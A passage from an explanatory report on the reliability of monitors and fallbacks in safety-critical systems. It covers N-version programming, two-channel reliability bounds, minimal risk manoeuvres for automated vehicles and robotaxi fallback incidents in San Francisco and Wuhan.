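The total rate of harm is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one harm every 480,000 hours. Without the monitor and fallback, it would be one every 1,000 hours.

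Demonstrating the total directly would take about 1.4 million hours of testing without harm. Testing the parts separately could be much easier, but only if testers create failures of the main system deliberately. By the zero-failure rule, about 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure would support the main system's figure, and the monitor and the fallback would each need about 3,000 successful demands. The main system fails dangerously only once in 1,000 hours, so waiting for 3,000 real failures would take 3 million hours. Tests with artificial failures are useful only if those failures resemble the real ones.

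The figure for harm per false trigger is also hard to test. Supporting 10⁻⁵ by counting alone would require 300,000 harmless fallbacks, which would take 30 million hours of operation at the assumed trigger rate. If the true figure were 10⁻³, false triggers would cause 10⁻⁵ harms per hour, five times as many as the main system's failures.

A more sensitive monitor can therefore make the whole system less safe. If a lower threshold halved the missed failures but produced ten times as many false triggers, the first term would fall to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second would rise to 10⁻⁶, for a total of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher than before.

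Both m and b apply once the main system has already failed, so figures from ordinary operation may be too low. If 1 per cent of the main system's failures come from a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a dirty camera that both use, m rises to about 1.1 per cent and the harm rate to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly six times the original estimate.

### Why separately written programs fail together

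Giving the monitor its own camera removes one shared cause of failure, but two programs can still contain the same mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to prevent this through N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and a voter accepts the majority answer. When they estimated reliability, they assumed that the programs would fail independently.

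Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 acceptance tests before entering the experiment.

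The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases in 1984. They compared the answers with those of another program that had been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases.

Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases if the failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from Virginia often failed on the same cases as programs from Irvine, so similar teaching at one university could not explain the result.

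Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but rounding made the assumption fail in borderline cases. More than one programmer also tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also indicates a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

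Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Their programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their courses. But the student with the most experience of real-time programming also made mistakes that others made. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method could be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

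Programs can fail together even if their authors share no particular misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard. Each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands, chosen independently, and never on the easy ones. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. The chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

This is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying the overall failure rates would give, because each program fails only on hard demands, where the other has a 10 per cent chance of failing too.

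Wrongly assuming that programs fail independently matters most when the reliability target is very demanding. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that vote once a second, each with a 10⁻⁶ chance of failing on a given run. If the programs fail independently, the voting system has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing in an hour. If they don't, that chance could be anywhere up to about 10⁻². Establishing independence by testing would require measuring how rarely two programs fail together, which takes as long as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

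The high cost of writing several programs once limited N-version programming largely to safety-critical work. Large language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Lower cost does not make failures independent. Versions written by the same model could well share more mistakes than versions from separate human teams, although someone would have to measure this.

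### One reliable channel and one that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. They consider a protection system with two channels, A and B, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. Channel A is complex, so an assessor claims only that its probability of failure on demand is small, while channel B is simple enough that it may have no faults.

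Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only when both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

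The multiplication is valid because B's imperfection is a fixed property that does not vary between easy and hard demands. If an assessor already knows p_A, learning that B contains a fault therefore does not change the chance that A will fail on the next demand. Learning that B has failed on that demand would change it, because the demand is then more likely to be a hard one. A channel that fails once in 1,000 demands, paired with one that has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, supports a claim of 10⁻⁵. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁶ without further evidence about how they fail together.

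"Perfect" here means free of any fault that could violate the critical safety requirements, including an error in the specification. The channels must also share almost nothing, because a single faulty sensor or misunderstood requirement could make both fail.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. Seeing A fail in testing could make the assessor doubt that anyone understood the requirements, and so lower confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put these doubts into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that the system certainly fails if such a fault exists. The bound becomes

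C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the case with no common fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which give about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both estimates improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

P_A and P_B need different kinds of evidence. Tests on representative demands can support values of P_A down to about 10⁻⁴. For P_B, the assessor relies on channel B's simplicity, formal proof and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has much experience judging such a probability. If B fails even once during the final assessment, the developers must replace it.

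An assessor can also state confidence in each claim instead of an average. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸. This result comes from multiplying the two bounds and adding the two doubts, and it holds whether or not the assessor's beliefs are independent. However, the remaining 15 per cent of doubt is large, and the method gives no bound on how bad the system might be in that case. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the problem of linked beliefs in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, and also allow for a "quasi-perfect" channel, which has a tiny chance of failing instead of none.

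### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Littlewood developed this argument after helping to assess the Sizewell B power station in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Besides tripping the reactor, the system tests its own hardware and manages spare components, so nobody thought it plausible to claim the software was perfect. The secondary system can also trip the reactor by itself, but it is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software.

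Experts accepted a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the primary system, instead of the original 10⁻⁴, because there were gaps in the evidence. Analysts had examined its code with the MALPAS tool, in the largest exercise of its kind at the time, but Littlewood writes that some of the more complex parts could not be analysed. The tests were intensive but were not statistically representative of real demands, so they could not directly support a failure probability. The weaker claim proved acceptable after the safety case for the whole plant was re-examined.

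The statistical testing that followed licensing involved 46,000 demands, the number that would support 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence if none failed.

The two-channel bound shows why accepting a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the software-based primary system could be reasonable. Suppose the hard-wired system had a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect and common faults had a probability of 10⁻⁵. These are Littlewood and Rushby's illustrative values, not the figures claimed for Sizewell B. The bound on the probability of both systems failing would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ if the primary system's failure probability were 10⁻³, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ if it were 10⁻⁴. Making the software ten times more reliable would therefore cut the bound by slightly less than half. If the reactor needed to trip once a year, the two systems would fail together, on average, at most once in 50,000 years in the first case and once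 in about 90,000 years in the second.

British regulators also limit how much credit an operator can take for having two systems. By 2012 their guidance for civil nuclear plants recommended claiming a probability of common-cause failure no lower than 10⁻⁵. Under that limit, a backup can reduce a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³ by at most a factor of a hundred, even if the operator proves that the backup has no faults of its own. The figure is a judgement, but it stops an operator from claiming an extremely low probability by multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities and overlooking a shared cause.

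### Aircraft cannot simply stop

A reactor operator who receives a false alarm can shut the reactor down at the loss of some electricity. Trains can also be stopped. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. A red signal delays trains but usually leaves them safe.

The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control the wing panels called slats and flaps. When the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, the control system disconnected after a short delay. This avoided a possible malfunction, but the aircraft lost the control system while still in the air, so safety depended on whether the crew could continue the flight and land using backup procedures.

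Some aircraft fallbacks are manoeuvres. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on fighter aircraft takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the system's fallback as a predefined roll and pull. The system must start the manoeuvre while there is enough height to complete it, and the aircraft must be able to fly on afterwards.

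Failure targets are also much lower for aircraft than for reactor protection. Littlewood and Rushby give one explanation for the aircraft target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If engineers identify 100 failures that could each destroy an aircraft, and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each must occur at a rate below about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

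For a subsystem that runs continuously, the two-channel argument uses a failure rate instead of a probability per demand. If the operational channel fails F times per hour and the monitor has a probability P of being imperfect at detecting failures, undetected failures occur at most F × P times per hour, apart from those with a shared cause. Other equipment still has to replace the lost function, so the harm-rate formula also needs a term for the chance that this equipment fails. Aviation guidelines already suggest that a subsystem can reach the strictest level, A, with an operational channel built only to level C if its monitor meets level A.

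Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* applies the argument to computers that must finish each calculation before a deadline, as in electronic flight controls. One channel performs every function, and engineers measure how often it misses a deadline. A second channel performs only the critical functions, and engineers prove that it always finishes in time. A failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for the first and a 10⁻³ chance that the second is imperfect would give at most 10⁻⁷ timing failures per hour, which is still a hundred times the aviation target.

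Burns and Littlewood also give a reason to be careful with proofs. In 1994, researchers published a proof that messages on a widely used type of car network would arrive on time. Engineers relied on it in at least 20 million cars before others found a flaw in 2007. The flaw did not make any messages late, because the designs had spare capacity.

An Airbus A340 came close to disaster in 2005 because its low-fuel warning depended on the computers it was meant to check. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two of the four engines lost power because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever appeared to be working better. The computer in use could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device had measured the low fuel level, but the warning system used that measurement only if both control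 computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

The designers had probably added that condition to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. An uneven distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight, and a false alarm would have caused little trouble, since the pilots would only have had to follow their usual checks.

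A false alarm was far more dangerous on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll rate above that limit as implausible, and therefore as evidence of a fault in the electronic link that carried the data. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to regain control.

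The monitor had worked as specified, like the landing software at Warsaw. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design for this subsystem. They suggest a fault-tolerant data link, or checksums, which would let the equipment detect corrupted data without judging whether the aircraft's motion was plausible.

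## How an automated vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition

A driverless car has an easier fallback than an airliner because it can stop within seconds, but it is not always safe once stopped. Other drivers may hit it at full speed if it stops in a motorway lane, whereas it is much less exposed on a wide shoulder. The car therefore has to find a suitable place to stop as well as apply the brakes.

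SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels of driving automation in J3016. Under J3016, a successful fallback ends in a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The driving that brings the vehicle to an MRC is called the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM).

The levels differ in who has to achieve the MRC, as law professor Bryant Walker Smith explains in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. At level 3 the ADS drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted, and under J3016 that person is expected to reach the MRC. A level 3 system may still stop the car if the person does not respond, but its developer doesn't promise a good stopping place. At levels 4 and 5 the ADS has to reach the MRC without human help, which is why a robotaxi with nobody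 at the wheel needs level 4. A level 4 system works only within its ODD, while a level 5 system has no such limit.

### Deciding that the trip has to end

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) gives three examples of events that can start a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM): part of the automated driving system (ADS) or the car fails, the ADS is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), or the person in a level 3 car does not take over when asked. The MRM is a last resort, so a car that only needs to pause for a change in the weather, and is still within its ODD, does not start one. Once an MRM has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically.

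The standard does not cover how to detect a failure or decide to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires both steps but leaves the method to the manufacturer. The ADS has to diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task. It only has to respond safely to a fault that does not significantly reduce its performance, but it has to perform an MRM if a fault prevents it from driving. If the ADS fails to notice a fault, it does not respond at all, and m in the harm-rate formula represents these misses.

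The ADS also has to recognise the limits of its ODD, including limits on rain, snow, fog, light levels, lane markings and road type, and to anticipate leaving it. This is easy at the edge of a mapped area, where the car can plan its stop in advance. Fog may appear without warning, and the car then has to carry out its manoeuvre in conditions it was not designed for.

Stopping too readily also creates risks. Under the European Commission's 2026 amendment on automated valet parking, a car that only appears to have left its operational design domain, perhaps because of a brief positioning error, may continue once it has confirmed its location. If it detects damage or misuse, it must go directly to the minimal risk condition. The amendment also requires tests with artificial failures, in which testers cover a sensor, cut its data connection or interrupt the wireless signal.

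### Choosing where to stop

The best available stopping place depends on which of the vehicle's systems still work. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might have to stop immediately.

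ISO divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane, which are either straight stops or in-lane stops, and stops on the road shoulder. The 2024 standard sets detailed requirements and tests only for the two lane stops, so the last row of the table describes what a shoulder stop needs in practice.

| Manoeuvre | Sensing | Control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Obstacles ahead, as far as the car can still detect them | Braking, while keeping the car stable | The car may leave its lane on a bend |
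| In-lane stop | Lane boundaries and obstacles ahead | Braking and steering | The car blocks a lane |
| Shoulder stop | Free space on the shoulder, and traffic beside and behind | Braking, steering and often engine power | The car has to keep driving for longer |

On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that brakes from 100 km/h in a straight line over 96 metres stops about 4.7 metres to the side of the lane's path, which is more than the width of a lane. An in-lane stop avoids this, but the car must be able to locate the lane. Visible markings are the usual guide, though the standard also accepts other evidence, such as crash barriers, magnetic markers or the car's position on a digital map. A car with a good map could therefore stay in its lane when snow hides the markings.

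Stopping on the shoulder requires much more of the vehicle than braking in its own lane. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in the lane farthest from the shoulder of a three-lane motorway. If each of its three sideways moves takes 5 seconds, it will travel about 420 metres before it starts to brake and more than 500 metres before it stops. Its sensors, steering and power have to last for 22 seconds, compared with 7 for braking in its own lane. The ADS has to assess whether they will last that long, and whether crossing two lanes with damaged equipment is more dangerous than blocking one. The ISO framework also allows it to switch from one type of manoeuvre to another.

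The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry document, considers a car whose main power supply fails and whose backup then fails or runs out. The ADS can no longer work, so the car can only stop in its path, which is better than rolling on until it slows down by itself or hits something. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy. It is a function of the vehicle, not the ADS, and takes over when the ADS can no longer control the car well enough to reach an MRC.

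### Braking without causing a crash behind

The EU regulation requires the ADS to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) during an MRM, and to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. The ADS may brake harder after a severe failure.

At the braking rate used in the pedestrian example, 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at v metres per second stops in v / 4 seconds and v² / (2 × 4) metres. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), it takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop. At 100 km/h, it takes 6.9 seconds and 96 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the time but quadruples the distance. A half-second delay before the brakes engage adds 7 metres at the lower speed and 14 at the higher.

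The limit protects people in the cars behind. If a driver is following one second behind at 100 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver can avoid hitting it by braking at about 4.7 m/s², which most cars can manage on a dry road. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver would need about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The goal in ISO's standard is likewise the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest. Collision avoidance keeps running, so the car can still brake hard for a pedestrian.

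If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the ADS has to work within whatever capacity remains. With only 2 m/s² of deceleration available, stopping from 100 km/h takes 13.9 seconds and 193 metres.

### Warning others, calling for help and driving on

As soon as the ADS detects a major failure, it has to alert the occupants, any operator and other road users, for example by switching on the hazard lights. It also has to signal that it plans to enter the MRC. After the car stops, the ADS has to keep it stationary, which ISO calls standstill management. On a slope, releasing the accelerator is not enough to do this.

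Passengers in a vehicle approved under the EU regulation can request an MRM. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must have a way out of the stationary vehicle. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must be able to call the operator over an audiovisual link. The operator must be able to open a powered door and see inside and around the vehicle through cameras.

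The operator is not allowed to drive the car remotely, but once the car has stopped, the operator can ask the ADS to move it to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever equipment still works. At that speed, moving 50 metres takes half a minute. Such a move is useful when the car is blocking a junction, but the operator has to be able to tell that the way is clear.

The car may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. Self-checks suit a fault the system can test directly, such as a lost data connection. They are weaker evidence when the fault comes and goes or affects the part that runs the checks.

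The regulation also requires the ADS, after a collision, to aim to stop the car and then perform an MRM. The ADS may not resume normal operation until self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the car is in a safe operational state. The order matters because a car that has hit someone may do further harm by driving to the kerb, and checking that the steering and sensors work does not show whether a person is under the car.

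### Whether every stop counts as success

J3016 allows the MRC to vary with the type of failure, the ODD and the conditions at the time. Smith objects that this can make the definition circular. If the MRC is whatever state the ADS can achieve in its circumstances, the ADS always achieves it. Any system that reliably stops the car when nobody takes over would therefore qualify as level 4, and level 3 would disappear. Yet the standard example of level 3 has long been a system that stops the car, but does not consistently move it to the shoulder, if the driver does not respond.

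He proposes two terms instead. The attainable MRC is the best state the car can reach given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is defined the same way but leaves out the limits of the ADS. Unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it, the expected MRC is a stop outside any active lane of traffic.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect ADS may be unable to reach the shoulder. The minimal risk condition it can be expected to reach is then a stop in the lane, with hazard lights on and a call for help. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road for every vehicle.

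The attainable and expected MRCs differ if a car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The engine, brakes and steering still work and the shoulder is free, but the ADS cannot detect whether the way there is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, so that is the attainable MRC. The expected MRC is still a stop on the shoulder, which the ADS has failed to reach. Smith does not think such a failure necessarily means the ADS is badly designed, though in many such cases it may have too little redundancy. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane, but an ADS can be built with backup sensors.

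By this test, BSI's shuttle with the damaged lidar would also have failed if a shuttle with a working ADS could have pulled over.

The definition of an MRC affects the failure rate used in a safety case. Suppose a fleet performs 1,000 fallbacks and every car stops, but 50 stop in a traffic lane because the ADS could not reach a free shoulder. The fallback's failure rate is zero if any stop counts as an MRC, but 5 per cent by Smith's standard. An assessor who used zero for b, the fallback's probability of failure in the harm-rate formula, would leave out the hazard that the fallback creates by stopping cars in traffic lanes.

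Smith concedes that the ADS is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle, both in theory and in practice. A brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes, might belong to either, and it is unclear whether the answer should depend on ordinary cars having the same part. The separation is even harder in a vehicle designed for automation from the start, because its systems are closely integrated. If the actuator fails and belongs to the vehicle, stopping in the lane may be the most anyone should expect, but if it belongs to the ADS, the same stop is a failure. Smith replies that J3016 already makes this distinction by defining a failure mitigation strategy as a function of the vehicle.

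His preference for stopping outside the lane also fits motorways better than slow city streets. On a street with a busy cycle lane beside the kerb, a car might put more people at risk by pulling over than by stopping where it is.

### The UN's "mitigated risk condition"

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In these rules, MRC stands for "mitigated risk condition". This is a weaker term than "minimal risk condition", because a car can mitigate a risk without reducing it to the minimum.

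Earlier drafts are an unreliable guide to the rules, because the late changes listed by UNECE (2026) included amendments to the fallback requirements. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for explanatory guidance, states that the requirements set out when a vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state should be. The proposed guidance would add that the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

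The guidance is not yet final. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum will consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. Even if adopted, it will only help interpret the regulation, since the May draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), adds no new obligations.

A vehicle that stops in a live lane could therefore count as having reached an MRC, which leaves Smith's objection largely unanswered. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes wording that would require every ADS, with or without a human fallback, to aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving its ODD. But ISO's standard allows the car to break a traffic rule during the manoeuvre if that reduces the risk.

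The UN rules also do not define an unsafe place to stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026) argues that manufacturers therefore do not have to report a vehicle that reaches an MRC in such a place. In September 2026 Canada proposed that the regulation name the lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as possible resting positions, and that it require the ADS to select an MRC as well as try to reach it. The United Kingdom listed the definition of the MRC among its open questions the same month. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the negotiating papers, a July revision of the guidance on failures to reach an MRC removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place. The drafters agreed to work later on cases in which that place may have contributed to a collision.

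## Road incidents in which the fallback itself created a hazard

The harm-rate formula includes a term for harm caused by the fallback itself. Robotaxi fallbacks created hazards in at least three incidents between 2023 and 2026, two in San Francisco and one in Wuhan, China.

### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The first car was in the next lane and only one car length ahead, so the Cruise car had very little time to react (Carrier Management, 2024). It ran her over and stopped. Then it began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels, and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) (Fortune, 2024). It reached about 7 mph while dragging her, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) order suspending Cruise's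 permits. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The software had detected a person but classified the crash as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired, found three errors that led the car to move. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and had its own position wrong.

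Pulling over would have been a reasonable response if the software had identified the collision correctly. After a scrape between two cars, moving to the kerb clears the lane and protects the people inside. But a safety argument for that manoeuvre has to assume that the ADS can tell what it hit and whether anyone is in the way, including underneath the vehicle. This assumption is less reliable after a collision, because the impact may damage sensors or leave a person where the sensors cannot detect them.

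Suppose that staying in the lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury from following traffic, and that driving off with someone under the car always causes one. Even if moving is otherwise harmless, it is safer only if the ADS can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that nobody is there. Cruise's car stopped and then pulled over, in the order that the EU's post-collision rule prescribes, so following that order alone would not have protected the pedestrian.

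The published account comes mostly from investigators whom Cruise paid. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and Exponent examined the technical cause. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not mention GM's internal discussions. Exponent's findings are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the client. Koopman's (2024) safety analysis is based on the same two documents, one of them redacted, so it does not independently confirm the facts.

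Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. That account alone would have described a successful emergency stop. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV said in part that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise eventually closed its robotaxi business.

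### Waymo: waiting for answers at dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests delayed the answers (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

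Waymo gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues robotaxi permits. Its cars had no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

By then the stationary cars were obstructing emergency services. At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. In comments to the CPUC, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, cites three events in which automated vehicles directly affected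 the fire department's response.

City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. They made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, and at least one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the overload that stranded the cars also slowed the calls that could have got them moved.

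A car that waits for confirmation is safe only if someone answers soon. It is reasonable to expect a quick answer when one set of traffic lights fails, but not when the lights fail across a third of the city.

### How a fleet overloads its remote staff

The following figures are invented. A company has 50 remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 100 requests a minute. It has 800 cars on the road. Each car meets a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation half the time:

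800 / 2 × 0.5 = 200 requests a minute

In the first minute, 100 requests go unanswered. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when 400 cars, half the fleet, are stopped at intersections and the 400 still driving send only 100 requests a minute. Each request then takes four minutes instead of 30 seconds.

With the same software, 100 cars would send 25 requests a minute, which the same staff could easily handle, so a trial on that scale would not reveal the problem. Above about 400 cars, the company has to hire more staff or make the cars ask less often. If the cars asked at one dark signal in five, the full fleet of 800 would send at most 80 requests a minute.

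Waymo's average load was much lower than this. If its cars met the 7,000 dark signals over five hours, they crossed about 23 a minute. Waymo told the city that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet. At 30 seconds a request, they could answer 140 a minute, so even a request at every signal should not have overwhelmed them on average. Requests must have peaked far above the average, each must have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or the workers must have been busy with other cities. CBS News also reports that cars lost their mobile connection, which would have delayed answers however many people were on duty. The number of requests each minute and the time each took would show how much each cause contributed.

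Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed, according to Fortune (2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra remote staff would help only if the cars could still connect to them. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

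At a CPUC conference in January 2026, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, but the company did not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later gave the commission data on individual stoppages. SFMTA cautions that the city's records cannot fully show the effect on emergency response. In August, a letter from CPUC (2026) about another Waymo filing noted that staff had asked the company for more detail on keeping riders safe during disruptions.

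Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update that lets cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures and training for first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). By the time of a City Hall hearing in March 2026, Waymo could also alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so cars don't need to request help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

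These changes address the overload directly, but they also remove a human check. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings ended in a crash, the zero-failure bound would only put the chance of a crash below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing. At that limit, a similar blackout could lead to about three crashes. A remote worker also approved some of the crossings, so those are weaker evidence about cars that cross without approval.

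### Apollo Go: stopping in fast traffic

Baidu, a Chinese internet and AI company, runs hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of them stopped. Some stopped in the middle lane of elevated ring roads with no traffic lights, while other vehicles passed on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One car's screen displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came.

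Police said that passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported that the doors could be opened from inside, but some passengers stayed in their cars because of the heavy traffic and called the police. A passenger named Lu sat in a stationary car on an elevated road while lorries sped past. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report, says that his emergency calls failed and that the car drove itself to the shoulder after nearly two hours. He still didn't dare get out, because he had nowhere to walk. The stopped cars also put drivers behind them at risk, and 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes several rear-end collisions.

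The police gave the preliminary cause as a "system malfunction". Two more specific explanations conflict. The 凤凰网科技 article attributes the stops to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" stop in the lane. This fits what customer service told passengers about a network fault. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report that credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says Baidu engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop so they could collect data.

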